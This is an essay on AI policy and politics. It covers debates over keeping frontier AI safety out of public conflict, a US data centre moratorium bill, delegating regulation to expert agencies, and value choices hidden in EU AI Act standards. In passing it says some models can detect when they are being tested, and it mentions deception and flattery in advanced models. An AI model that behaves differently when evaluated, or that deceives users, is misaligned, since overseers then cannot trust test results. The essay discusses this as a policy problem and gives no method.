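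Policy can also be erratic when voters have little to do with it. The ChinaTalk interview describes the official reaction to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. Alarmed banks contacted the Treasury, and an administration that had promised to leave AI alone intervened heavily. The resulting arrangements suit software, because defenders with early access to a model can fix the flaws it finds. They would offer little protection against a model that could design pathogens, since nobody can stockpile vaccines against every disease it might create. Leicht blames the overreaction on the government's failure to build expertise beforehand. That is probably right, but it means that keeping an issue out of public conflict isn't enough to produce careful policy.

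### Issues that can avoid attention and issues that can't

Leicht doesn't recommend keeping every issue out of public conflict. Job losses will become a major public issue whatever advocates do, and Congress would never pass large-scale redistribution without public pressure. On such issues, Leicht advises people to prepare ideas that politicians will want later. For instance, an expert could persuade populists now that a higher corporate income tax would be as popular as a special tax on AI tokens and would work better. Public anger is also effective at blocking proposals, as the defeat of the moratorium on state AI laws showed.

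Leicht argues that frontier safety and international treaties should be treated as technical issues, because they need precision and most voters aren't yet demanding action on them. On these issues, Leicht wants companies and safety groups to compromise early and use their political money to keep the subject out of campaigns. Leicht thinks this would be fairly cheap, since politicians have little stake in an issue before they raise it.

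The difficult cases are those that need precision but can't be settled quietly, usually because companies refuse to accept any rule. Leicht admits that safety groups then have good reason to go public, and warns companies that if they block moderate rules now, they will face harsher ones later. The quiet strategy therefore depends on the threat of public conflict. Companies have reason to compromise with experts if they fear public anger, but they would have less to fear if every safety group took Leicht's advice.

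Frontier safety may no longer be a quiet issue. In the ChinaTalk interview, Leicht doubted that catastrophic risk would become a big political issue. But *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) describes a September meeting in suburban New Jersey where residents asked their representative about "recursively self-improving" machines, meaning AI systems that build better versions of themselves. One meeting can't show how widespread this concern is, but the residents raised it without a technical briefing. The same weekend, leaders of several AI companies called for slower development. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Leicht said he thought Congress was unlikely to act in time.

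In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht (2026) predicted in January that the best chance for a federal law would come just after the midterms and end once candidates began competing for presidential nominations, probably in late 2027. Leicht expects negotiators in this period to reject any standalone frontier rule, and suggests the less quiet approach of attaching it to something voters care about, which Petropoulos would recognise as bargaining. A child-safety law, for example, could require tests for deception and flattery, which are also problems in the most advanced models.

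### The data centre moratorium

Leicht's main example of what goes wrong is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced on 25 March 2026. It would stop the construction and expansion of data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models, until the country has strong national safeguards. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) lists three conditions for lifting the ban: AI must be safe and effective, its economic gains must reach workers, and it must not raise electricity prices or harm communities or the environment. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without similar protections.

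Sanders argued that Congress was far behind in understanding AI, that a few "billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" should not decide the future alone, and that the pause would give democracy time to catch up. According to NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*, he also spoke of a threat to humanity's existence. Ocasio-Cortez named harms that had already happened, including surveillance by immigration authorities, sexual deepfakes of women and children, and higher electricity bills. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) observed that data centres are the most visible part of AI in many communities. More than 100 of those communities had already passed moratoriums. The industry's Data Center Coalition replied that a national moratorium could ration access to digital services.

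Leicht thinks this wing of the Democratic Party would have turned against AI anyway, because the issue fits its long campaign against corporate power. Safety advocates sped up the change and supplied some of the language. As a result, they became associated with a proposed pause that Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* describes as harmful even for people who care only about catastrophic risk. If the United States paused alone, money, chips and researchers would gradually move to other countries, including some that no democracy could influence. A pause would therefore need an international treaty, which takes years. Politicians facing an election would pass the domestic pause and promise the treaty later. Negotiators would also drop the safety provisions first, because workers and environmental groups have far more supporters than AI safety does.

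A change in the sponsors' publicity fits this prediction. In March, the first condition covered products that threaten "the future of humanity". *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 24 June 2026) replaced that phrase with "long-term economic and social stability". But Ocasio-Cortez still spoke of existential harm, and the House version kept the export ban, which Leicht had expected a broad coalition to give up.

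Leicht also worried that moderates would attack the pause to prove they were moderate, and two Democratic senators, Mark Warner and John Fetterman, denounced it within hours. AP's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber. Still, it doesn't seem to have discouraged moderates from working on AI regulation. The three frontier-model bills before Congress in December resemble Leicht's plan, which starts with transparency and whistleblower protection, then builds up independent auditors, and adds stricter rules only when audits show where they are needed.

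### The case against a popular movement

In September 2025, Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* argued that safety groups and their funders should not try to create mass support. One reason is that nobody knows yet which rules will work, so advocates have to keep changing what they ask for. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, would now be campaigning for something unworkable. A few experts can revise a demand quickly, but people who have marched for it may see the change as a betrayal.

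Leicht compares this with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united very different people behind one demand but couldn't move them to another cause. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because although the UK Independence Party collapsed after the referendum, its former leader, Nigel Farage, later rallied many of the same voters behind Reform UK, mainly over immigration. By 2025, Reform UK led national opinion polls. Movements can evidently change their demands, although this one did so by taking up a more popular grievance, which is Leicht's next concern.

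Most people who distrust AI are thinking about jobs, children, the environment or the power of tech companies. A movement large enough to matter would have to recruit them, and they would soon outnumber the people who joined because of catastrophic risk. Leicht's *The Flood*, written in mid-2026, describes something like this happening. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte had published a draft bill that would have turned the strongest state rules for frontier models into federal law, with better enforcement, in exchange for preemption of many state laws. Leicht considered the safety gains real. But safety groups had allied with unions and child-safety campaigners who would never accept preemption, and one safety group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan. One advertisement showed a candlelight vigil for dead children and didn't discuss frontier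 safety.

Leicht fears that politicians who saw those advertisements will avoid proposing compromises. That may be true, but the groups that refused the deal can reasonably reply that the bills on offer by December would have left stronger state laws in place, although none of those bills had passed.

Politicians might also dismiss a movement as astroturf, a campaign that wealthy backers have organised to look spontaneous. Senators turned against the moratorium partly because they believed the public anger was real. If safety funders had spent the previous year recruiting the callers, supporters of the moratorium could have said so, and senators might have discounted genuine callers as well. Leicht reports that senior officials in the Trump administration already watch where AI safety money goes.

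Finally, Leicht expects a movement's worst behaviour to damage the reputation of expert groups. Radical activists can sometimes help moderates by making them look reasonable. In experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that people became more supportive of a moderate group when a radical group in the same movement used extreme tactics. But this requires the moderates to look separate from the radicals, and Leicht doubts that AI safety groups would, since many share funders and few outsiders can tell them apart. Leicht would rather support small organisations with a particular constituency, such as Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

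### How quiet issues become partisan

Other safety advocates who favour a quiet approach most fear that one party will make opposition to AI rules part of its identity. Their advice includes staying on neutral terms with AI ethics advocates, whom they expect voters to associate with the left, and getting experts from both parties to agree on the facts before politicians have to take a position.

Supporters of keeping AI regulation technical often rely on *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), in which the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones describe policy as long periods of calm with sudden breaks, a pattern called punctuated equilibrium. During the calm, a small circle of officials, legislators and interest groups manages an issue in technical language, and policy changes slowly. A disaster or a new way of describing the problem can then bring in party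 leaders and the public, and policy can change quickly.

Baumgartner and Jones's theory doesn't imply that the calm state is better. One of their main cases is nuclear power, which a friendly circle of officials and companies ran for years after the Second World War. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and regulated its safety. Critics won stricter safety rules by breaking up that arrangement in public.

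Gun control is the usual warning against letting regulation become a public conflict. That conflict was under way by 1968, when President Johnson asked Congress for national registration and licensing after the assassinations of Martin Luther King and Robert Kennedy, failed to get them, and publicly blamed the gun lobby. Simple accounts date it to 1977 and say that officials and experts had until then treated guns as a question of crime and public safety. That year did matter, because activists took over the National Rifle Association's annual meeting in Cincinnati and turned a group for hunters and marksmen into a campaign for gun rights. The parties took much longer to divide over the issue. When the House passed background checks in 1993, 54 Republicans voted for them and 69 Democrats voted against. More careful drafting by experts probably could not have stopped millions of gun owners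 from organising.

Advocates of keeping AI regulation technical and out of public conflict see a hopeful example in the effort to protect the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy this layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production, and the US Senate approved the treaty unanimously. Advocates attribute this success to clear evidence, a technical approach and help from industry.

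All three came later than this suggests. American consumers began giving up spray cans in the 1970s, and the government banned most CFC sprays in 1978, while manufacturers disputed the science. DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits only in 1986. The following spring, newspapers reported that the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, had suggested hats and sunglasses as an alternative to a treaty, and the ridicule helped those in the Reagan administration who wanted strong limits. Governments also acted before scientists had established what caused the hole over Antarctica, as Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, emphasised in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991).

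Experts became more important after the treaty. Its members can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new agreement, and technical panels advise them on which substitutes are ready. This part of the history supports Leicht's belief in precision, but the precise work came after the public fight.

### Secret Congress

In 2021 the newsletter Slow Boring popularised a related idea called Secret Congress, which is that Congress often passes bipartisan laws because the public isn't watching. Voters tend to credit a well-known new law to the president, so members of the other party have reason to block it even if they like what it does. They can safely vote for an obscure one. Slow Boring's examples include a rewrite of federal schools policy, a $305 billion transport law and a ban on plastic microbeads in cosmetics. It also cites research by the political scientist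 Frances Lee, which found that the parties in Congress move further apart on an issue when the president champions it.

Comparing quiet successes with loud failures gives only weak evidence that attention makes bills fail. Few people have strong feelings about microbeads, so a bill to ban them would attract little attention and pass easily, even if attention had no effect on votes. Famous bills may fail because the parties really disagree about them. Lee's research partly answers this objection, since it concerns what happens when a president takes up an issue.

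Some of the laws that people now credit to Secret Congress drew plenty of public attention. Stid, writing at the end of the 2021–22 Congress, counted a huge infrastructure law and federal protection for same-sex marriage among them. Gun legislation is a better test. Slow Boring lists the failure of a 2013 background-check bill as an example of what public attention does. Yet in June 2022, a month after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Congress passed its most significant gun law in almost three decades, with 15 Republican votes in the Senate. A few senators worked out the terms in private amid public demands for action. Lawmakers can evidently negotiate in private even when an issue has the public's attention, and a release test might need to consider both.

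### Delegating to experts

Even a carefully negotiated law can fail if politicians later refuse to enforce it. Economists have studied this problem most closely in monetary policy, where many countries have given control of interest rates to an independent central bank.

A government that wants to win an election can cut interest rates and let inflation rise. Unemployment falls for a while because wages lag behind prices. But workers learn to expect the inflation and ask for higher wages before prices rise, which leaves the country with more inflation and no extra jobs. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general problem in 1977. A policy that looks best in advance may no longer look best once people have relied on it, so they won't believe a government that promises to stick to it.

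Robert Barro and David Gordon turned this into a simple model in 1983. In a common version, where the harm from missing a target grows with the square of the miss, inflation settles at

λ × a × (U − U*)

Here U is the unemployment rate to which the economy returns, U* is the lower rate that politicians want, a is how far one point of surprise inflation reduces unemployment, and λ is how much politicians care about unemployment compared with inflation. If U is 5 per cent, U* is 3 per cent, a is 1 and λ is 2, inflation settles at 4 per cent and unemployment stays at 5 per cent. Kenneth Rogoff suggested in 1985 that the government appoint a central banker who worries more about inflation than politicians do. If the banker's λ is 0.5, inflation settles at 1 per cent and unemployment is still 5 per cent.

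A release test could have the same weakness. Suppose a government promises to block any model that fails. A developer then spends billions of dollars on a model that fails narrowly, just before an election, while a foreign rival is about to release its own. The government will be tempted to grant a waiver. If developers expect this, they will spend less on safety. An agency whose leaders don't face voters could make the promise more believable.

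In 1997, Alan Blinder, an economist and former vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve, proposed extending the central bank model to other areas of policy. In *Is Government Too Political?*, he recalls defending the Fed's independence and gradually realising that the same defence applied to much else. Tax policy, for example, is also technical and involves costs that arrive years before the benefits. Blinder sketched an independent tax authority, without quite endorsing it. Congress would decide what to tax and how much to redistribute. The authority would either settle the details itself or design a complete package for Congress to approve or reject.

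Blinder would delegate a decision more readily if it depends on expertise more than on values, if it needs a long view, and if it affects most people in similar ways. As democratic safeguards, he wanted elected politicians to set the goals and appoint the leaders, the agency to explain itself in public, and Congress to be able to take back the power it delegated. He compared a delegating legislature to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would be tempted later.

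Some evidence from central banks supports insulating regulators from politics. In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found that, among rich countries, those with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth or unemployment. Blinder also credits independence with steadier growth, which their study did not find. Adam Posen argued that something else might explain the results, because countries with independent central banks also tend to have powerful financial industries that oppose inflation and defend the bank against politicians. If Posen is right, an AI agency would need powerful supporters too, and advocates who had kept the public out of the subject might have trouble finding them.

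Legal independence can also be fragile. Blinder wrote that no president had used the power to remove a Fed governor for cause. In August 2025, President Trump tried to remove Governor Lisa Cook.

The proposal has had little success. Blinder (2024), in *Will the twain ever meet?*, called it perhaps "too pie-in-the-sky". *Bank on Democracy (2020)* draws the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. It argues that if monetary policy is so much like other policy, voters should have as much control over it.

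### Whether AI safety resembles monetary policy

A release test easily meets one of Blinder's conditions, since it requires looking beyond the next election. It does worse on the balance between expertise and values, because someone has to decide how much risk to accept. It also gives everyone a little more safety while a few developers bear most of the direct cost. Blinder found such cases especially difficult. Interest groups do the most damage in them, which is a reason to leave the decision to experts, but someone also has to choose who loses, which is a reason to leave it to politicians.

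In the 2024 essay, Blinder imagines a policy that gives ten people $1 million each and costs 20 million people $1 each. The losses are twice the gains, but the ten winners will lobby for it and the 20 million losers won't notice. A lax rule for frontier models could work similarly. Blinder's remedy is to move such decisions away from politicians. Campaigners instead want to make the 20 million notice. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper gives them some support. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of corporate takeover rules in Europe and Japan, he found that managers usually got what they wanted as long as voters weren't paying attention. Leicht replies that AI safety groups now have money, expertise and access to officials, and so are much stronger than the campaigners who once took on tobacco companies.

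The biggest difference between AI regulation and central banking is that people can tell whether a central bank is succeeding. Congress told the Fed to pursue maximum employment and stable prices, and since 2012 the Fed has defined stable prices as 2 per cent inflation. When American inflation passed 9 per cent in June 2022, people could see that the Fed had missed its target.

An AI safety agency would mainly try to prevent events that have never happened. If the yearly risk of catastrophe under one agency were 1 in 100, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90 per cent. If a better agency reduced the yearly risk to 1 in 10,000, the chance would be 99.9 per cent. The risk would be a hundred times lower under the better agency, but after ten years both would very probably have the same record of no catastrophes.

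Leicht makes a similar point against a popular movement. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because they could count deaths, while AI safety has no such measure. But an agency would need one too. Without it, politicians couldn't easily tell whether a regulator was cautious, lazy or too close to the companies. An agency could count incidents, but the count would rise when companies reported more honestly. It could also use test results, but these are less reliable now that some models can detect when they are being tested.

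Better institutional design could help a little. *Institutions for Monetary Stability* proposes that politicians choose trustees for long terms, and that the trustees appoint central bank policymakers for shorter ones. The trustees would protect the policymakers from political pressure but could quickly replace anyone incompetent. This would suit AI regulation, where expertise goes out of date fast. But the proposal would also let the central bank choose its own goals, and that is much harder to defend for an AI regulator, which would be deciding how much risk of mass death is acceptable.

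Early decisions may also last longer than intended. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* argues that regulators should expect to revise AI rules as they learn, but warns that institutions prefer stability and that agreement is hard to reach a second time. Leicht wants experts to settle the precise questions before the public fight, but correcting their mistakes may itself require a public fight.

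### The democratic objection

Leicht admits to being troubled that this plan delays the public's say. *Seductive Salience* answers that elected representatives are entitled to try to solve a problem during their term, after which voters can judge the results. Leicht would give them at least until the next presidential election. In any case, AI is becoming so important that nobody could keep it from voters for long.

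Representatives do handle most subjects this way, and few people think it undemocratic that they write pension rules without a national debate. But Leicht also recommends spending political money to discourage politicians from raising the issue. Voters can't judge a record that candidates have good financial reasons not to mention. And if the compromise is hard to reverse, voters will be judging it after the main choices have been made.

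Scholars of depoliticisation deny that handing a decision to an agency takes politics out of it. Matthew Flinders and Jim Buller argued in 2006 that "arena-shifting" would be a more accurate name than "depoliticisation". The agency's choice still helps some people and harms others, but voters find it harder to hold a minister responsible for it. Moving the decision is itself political because it changes who can influence it. A union can picket a minister who ignores job losses, but it would have much more trouble persuading a committee of engineers.

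Colin Hay's *Why We Hate Politics* (2007) disputes Blinder's diagnosis as well. Blinder thought Americans had lost faith in government because it was too political, and that letting experts make more decisions might restore it. Hay thinks politicians have helped destroy that faith by giving decisions away. When politicians say they can't be trusted with interest rates, voters reasonably wonder why they should trust them with anything else, and have less reason to vote for people who control less. Neither claim is easy to test, since trust in government has fallen for many other reasons.

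*The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, which summarises a paper co-written by the political scientist Hahrie Han, makes a similar complaint, suggesting that many people who work on AI would like a democracy without the politics. The complaint applies only partly to Leicht. The plan in *Seductive Salience* depends on hard bargaining between interests, though most of the people affected wouldn't take part.

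An agency could meet some of these objections by publishing its reasons, inviting comments and holding public hearings. Even if few people attended, critics would at least know where to take their objections. Blinder demanded more openness from his proposed tax authority than the Fed practised at the time, but he also insisted that elected politicians set the goals. For a release test, Congress would have to decide in public how much risk of catastrophe to accept and who should pay to reduce it before the experts could begin.

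## Whether technical rules can avoid choices about values

The European Union has tried to separate political decisions from technical ones, much as Blinder proposed. Its AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan, and leaves specialists on standards committees to work out the details in harmonised standards. Their work is a good place to check whether technical rules can avoid choices about values.

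### How a standard acquires legal force

The European Commission traces the method to 1985, when the EU began limiting its product laws to "essential requirements" and leaving the technical details to standards bodies. Under the AI Act, the Commission starts the process by sending a formal request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are Europe's national standards bodies. The first request, sent in May 2023 before the Act had passed, covered ten subjects, including risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. The Commission sent an amended request in 2025.

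CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. More than 1,000 experts take part, according to *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge's June 2026 study of how the EU controls the bodies that write its AI standards. By November 2025 the committee had published or started 40 standards, and it intended 31 of them to support the Act.

The experts write a draft, outsiders can comment on it during a public enquiry, and the finished text goes to the Commission. If the Commission thinks the standard satisfies the law, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators then presume that a company following the standard complies with the part of the Act it covers. A company may prove its compliance some other way, but this is usually slower and riskier, so most of the industry will probably follow the committee's wording. The European Parliament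 and national governments can object to a published standard, in which case the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw it.

### Value choices in the wording

*Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act*, by Michael Veale, a researcher at University College London, lists what a committee would have to decide under the Commission's original proposal. Negotiators later changed that draft, so each point needs checking against the law they adopted in 2024.

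| Subject | Proposal | Act as adopted | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining risk | Must be "judged acceptable" | Must be "judged to be acceptable" | How much risk is too much, and who judges |
| Data | "Relevant, representative, free of errors and complete" | "Relevant", "sufficiently representative" and as error-free and complete as possible for the purpose | What makes data relevant, and how representative is sufficient |
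| Bias | Examine data for "possible biases" | Examine data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination | Which measure of bias to use, and how large a gap to allow |
| Accuracy | "An appropriate level" | "An appropriate level" | Which mistakes matter most, and how many to allow |

Veale's main concern about risk was which dangers a developer has to look for. The proposal didn't specify whether it protected individuals or whole communities, or whether a system that stereotypes people does harm even if nobody loses a job or a loan. The final Act partly answers this by requiring developers to consider risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but only those they can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users better information. It still doesn't set an acceptable level of risk.

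Veale's example of doubtful data is crime records. Police record the crimes they observe, which depend partly on where they patrol. A developer who trains a crime-prediction system on these records assumes that recorded crime is a good enough substitute for all crime. The proposal required developers to examine their "relevant assumptions", and Veale asked who would decide what was relevant: the developer, the customer or the people the system affects. Negotiators dropped "relevant" from that clause but kept it in the requirement for the data itself.

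Veale also asked whether any level of accuracy would be too low, since the proposal required developers to declare a system's accuracy but set no minimum. The final Act doesn't set one either, although it asks the Commission to encourage better benchmarks and performance measures. These could establish how to count mistakes, but somebody would still have to decide how many to accept, and whether a developer must test a system in real workplaces or can rely on a cheaper laboratory trial.

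A committee can't easily avoid value choices by making a standard less specific. Veale gives the example of a system that warns its users when it is unsure of an answer. Deciding that 80 per cent confidence is low enough to need a warning is a value choice, but if the committee lets each developer pick a number, it has hardly written a standard. The European Commission's checklist for reviewing standards creates a similar difficulty, because a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices but should also avoid interpreting the law. A committee has to interpret the legal term "appropriate" to set a maximum error rate, and if it sets none, the choice is left to the developer.

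Some standards are nearly neutral. Hardly anyone's interests depend on the date format in a system's logs, and a shared definition of "error rate" helps people on every side of an argument. Neutrality is harder when a standards committee has to choose between different kinds of harm.

### One tool and two cut-offs

Suppose a bank uses a tool to score 1,000 people who want a loan. Of these, 800 would repay it and 200 wouldn't. The bank approves everyone who scores above a cut-off, and it is considering two:

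| | Lower cut-off | Higher cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections (people who would have repaid) | 50 | 120 |
| Wrongful approvals (people who won't repay) | 100 | 30 |
| Total mistakes | 150 | 150 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% |

The tool is equally accurate at both cut-offs, so a rule requiring 85 per cent accuracy wouldn't help the bank choose. The higher one prevents 70 bad loans but turns away 70 more people who would have repaid. If a bad loan does twice as much harm as a wrongful rejection, the lower cut-off causes 250 units of harm and the higher one 180, so the higher one is better. If a wrongful rejection does twice as much harm as a bad loan, the totals are 200 and 270, and the lower one is better.

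The bank will worry more about bad loans, because it loses the money, while someone who can't start a business because of a wrongful rejection will worry more about that mistake. An engineer could help them both by building a tool that makes fewer mistakes of each kind, and an analyst could work out the results for many other cut-offs. Neither could calculate how many bad loans are worth accepting to spare one reliable borrower a rejection.

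Tests for bias raise the same problem. Suppose the applicants belong to two groups, and the bank uses the lower cut-off:

| | Group A (550 people) | Group B (450 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 510 | 340 |
| Approved people who repay | 450 (88%) | 300 (88%) |
| All people who would repay | 460 | 340 |
| People who would repay but are rejected | 10 (2%) | 40 (12%) |

Approved applicants are equally likely to repay in both groups, so the tool passes one common test for bias. But a reliable borrower in group B is more than five times as likely to be rejected as one in group A.

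American courts have had a real dispute of this kind over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 per cent of white ones. Northpointe, the company that made it, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both races. The two findings could both be true. Researchers soon proved that when recorded reoffending rates differ between groups, an imperfect tool whose scores mean the same chance of reoffending in each group generally can't also have the same rates of false positives and false negatives in each.

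The adopted Act refers to unlawful discrimination, which narrows the choice a little. But European courts usually judge discrimination case by case and have set no general numerical test, so a committee can't copy one from the case law.

### Who writes the standards

People might accept a committee's value choices more readily if the committee represented everyone those choices affect. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) doubted that standards bodies had the expertise or the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged in written answers that including such rights in a product-safety law might be a "new challenge", but said it was not responsible for the content of the standards.

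It was replying to Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU. The group counted 143 members of the committee and found that 55 per cent represented companies or consultancies and 9 per cent civil society (Euronews, 2025). Microsoft and IBM had four members each. But the European Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire according to which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts make up more than half of the participants.

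The two counts may cover different people, and the category of independent experts could include some consultants. Outsiders have no good way to check, because the committee's online platform lists the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. A code of conduct also limits what participants may reveal about one another.

Headcounts are also a poor guide to influence, because a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting for years. The EU tries to compensate by funding groups that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment. On average it gives the consumer group €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000, but this money has to cover their work on standards of every kind. Some of these groups hold important positions. For example, the small-business group runs the working group drafting the standard on risk management.

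The Commission defends industry's large role by saying that companies have the technical knowledge and will have to use the standards. That is a good reason to include them, but it doesn't justify letting their experts decide how to weigh a bank's losses against an applicant's, since the standards also affect rejected applicants.

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings. The EU's Court of Justice had already ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the Commission must give the public access to them. The Ombudsman reminded the Commission that it also had a duty of "detailed monitoring" over the bodies that write the standards.

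The Commission replied that a draft standard has no legal effect until its reference appears in the Official Journal, and that releasing preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. According to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the Court has not decided whether the public has a right to see such papers. People can therefore read a standard once it applies to them, but may never learn who argued for which wording.

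Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) credits the Commission with taking steps to hold the standards bodies to account, reviewing the substance of their work and trying to involve civil society. It also encourages the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. The decision is reassuring about the Commission's supervision, but Anjinho was not asked whether a private committee should make these choices.

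### How the Commission keeps control

Hennessy and Mügge describe the EU as facing a dilemma, because it needs the standards bodies' expertise but the rules are too politically sensitive for it to give up control of them. The Commission has some control in every field, because it writes the request for standards, provides part of the funding and can refuse to publish a reference to a standard. It has gone further for AI, where seven officials attend the committee as non-voting observers. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts, and the Commission has decided to do the final review itself, a job it usually gives to outside consultants.

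This supervision revealed a value choice in the technical term "risk". The committee could have based its quality management standard on an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. But that standard treats risk mainly as danger to the organisation running the AI system, whereas the Act covers danger to people's health, safety and rights, so the Commission ruled it unsuitable. Under the international standard, a company could have managed its own risks well while its system wrongly rejected people.

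In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC suspended their normal consensus process and asked a small group to finish the six most delayed drafts. Hennessy and Mügge suspect that the Commission may have pressed for this, but couldn't show that it had. The Commission later told the Ombudsman that it had urged the two bodies to deal with the delays, which gives the suspicion some support. Much of the study's evidence on what happens inside the committee comes from ten off-the-record interviews, so other researchers can't easily check it.

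Tighter control makes the standards more answerable to a public institution, though the officials who exercise that control are unelected and work mostly out of public view. Hennessy and Mügge also warn that it could damage trust in European standards, because that trust depends partly on the belief that governments don't dictate them.

The first standard took more than three years from the original request. In October 2026 the Commission announced that it had published a reference to EN 18286:2026, on quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. Quality management was one of the easier subjects, because a committee can specify the procedures a company needs without deciding how many wrongful rejections are too many. Also in October, the Commission proposed changes to speed up standard-setting and give smaller companies a larger part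 in it, as EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reported.

The delays have also had political effects. Legislators amended the Act in 2026 and postponed its duties for high-risk systems, largely because companies had no standards to follow. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the law is expected to take full effect in 2028. In the meantime, people whose loan applications are rejected by a faulty tool will have less protection than Parliament originally promised.

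### The case for delegating anyway

Parliament still has reasons to leave the standards to committees. Its members don't know how to test a system against corrupted training data, and they would need years to correct a mistake that a committee could fix much sooner. Hennessy and Mügge mention both reasons and add a less flattering one, that politicians sometimes like to send sensitive questions where the public won't look. An official they interviewed said that people win arguments in these committees by knowing the subject and that political pressure doesn't work. If so, a well-informed consumer group has a better chance there than in a contest of lobbying budgets.

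Poor measurement can also make any policy fail, even one chosen democratically. In the loan example, the bank knows whether its past borrowers repaid, but it never learns whether the people it rejected would have. If it tested the tool only on past borrowers, it could report 50 wrongful rejections when the real number was 150. Voters might then support the lower cut-off to protect reliable applicants and get a system that turned away three times as many of them as expected, and only someone who understood the data could have warned them.

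Veale points out that reliable methods don't yet exist for many of the Act's requirements. A committee that has to write a standard anyway may write a weak one, which could then become accepted practice. More public debate wouldn't fix this technical failure.

### Who has to prove what

Lawmakers face a similar cut-off problem when they don't know how dangerous a technology is. They may burden harmless products if they act on thin evidence, but people may get hurt if they wait for strong evidence. How much proof they demand depends on which mistake they consider worse.

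Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, July 2025) that evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should produce more evidence. They recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more, protect outside researchers who look for flaws, and monitor harm once a model is in use. They recognised that fields disagree about what counts as good evidence. Health officials prefer randomised trials, for instance, while economic policymakers often rely on forecasts.

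Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had published *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* five months earlier, in response to previous calls of this kind. They value evidence too, but they think a high standard of proof favours some risks over others, because harms that are familiar and easy to count will meet it long before those that are new or hard to measure. AI companies also hold much of the evidence about their own models and can choose what to release. They note that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by asking for more research.

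That history is a little selective, because some early warnings turn out to be wrong. In 1977 Congress required warning labels on products containing saccharin, a sweetener that had caused bladder cancer in rats. It dropped the requirement in 2000, after scientists concluded that the way saccharin caused cancer in rats didn't apply to humans.

The two papers recommend many of the same measures, including rules that make companies disclose more. They differ mainly over what governments should do before the evidence is in. Casper and colleagues want lawmakers to start with rules that gather evidence, without waiting for proof of harm. Bommasani and colleagues say less about who should bear the risk in the meantime. Even a disclosure rule costs companies something, so someone has to decide that the information will be worth the cost before anyone has seen it.

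In American law, much can depend on who bears the burden of proof. A drug company must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. For industrial chemicals, the burden used to fall mostly on the government. In 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency banned most uses of asbestos, which was already known to cause cancer. Two years later a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban, partly because the agency hadn't shown that the ban was the least burdensome way to reduce the danger. The agency didn't ban the last type still in use until 2024.

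A release test for AI models would often give unclear results, especially if a model can detect that it is being tested. Under the MONITOR Act's approval rule, an unclear result could keep a model off the market. If the government instead had to prove that a model was dangerous before blocking it, the same result would let the model through. Improving the test would not settle which rule to adopt unless it made unclear results rare.

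### When research doesn't end the argument

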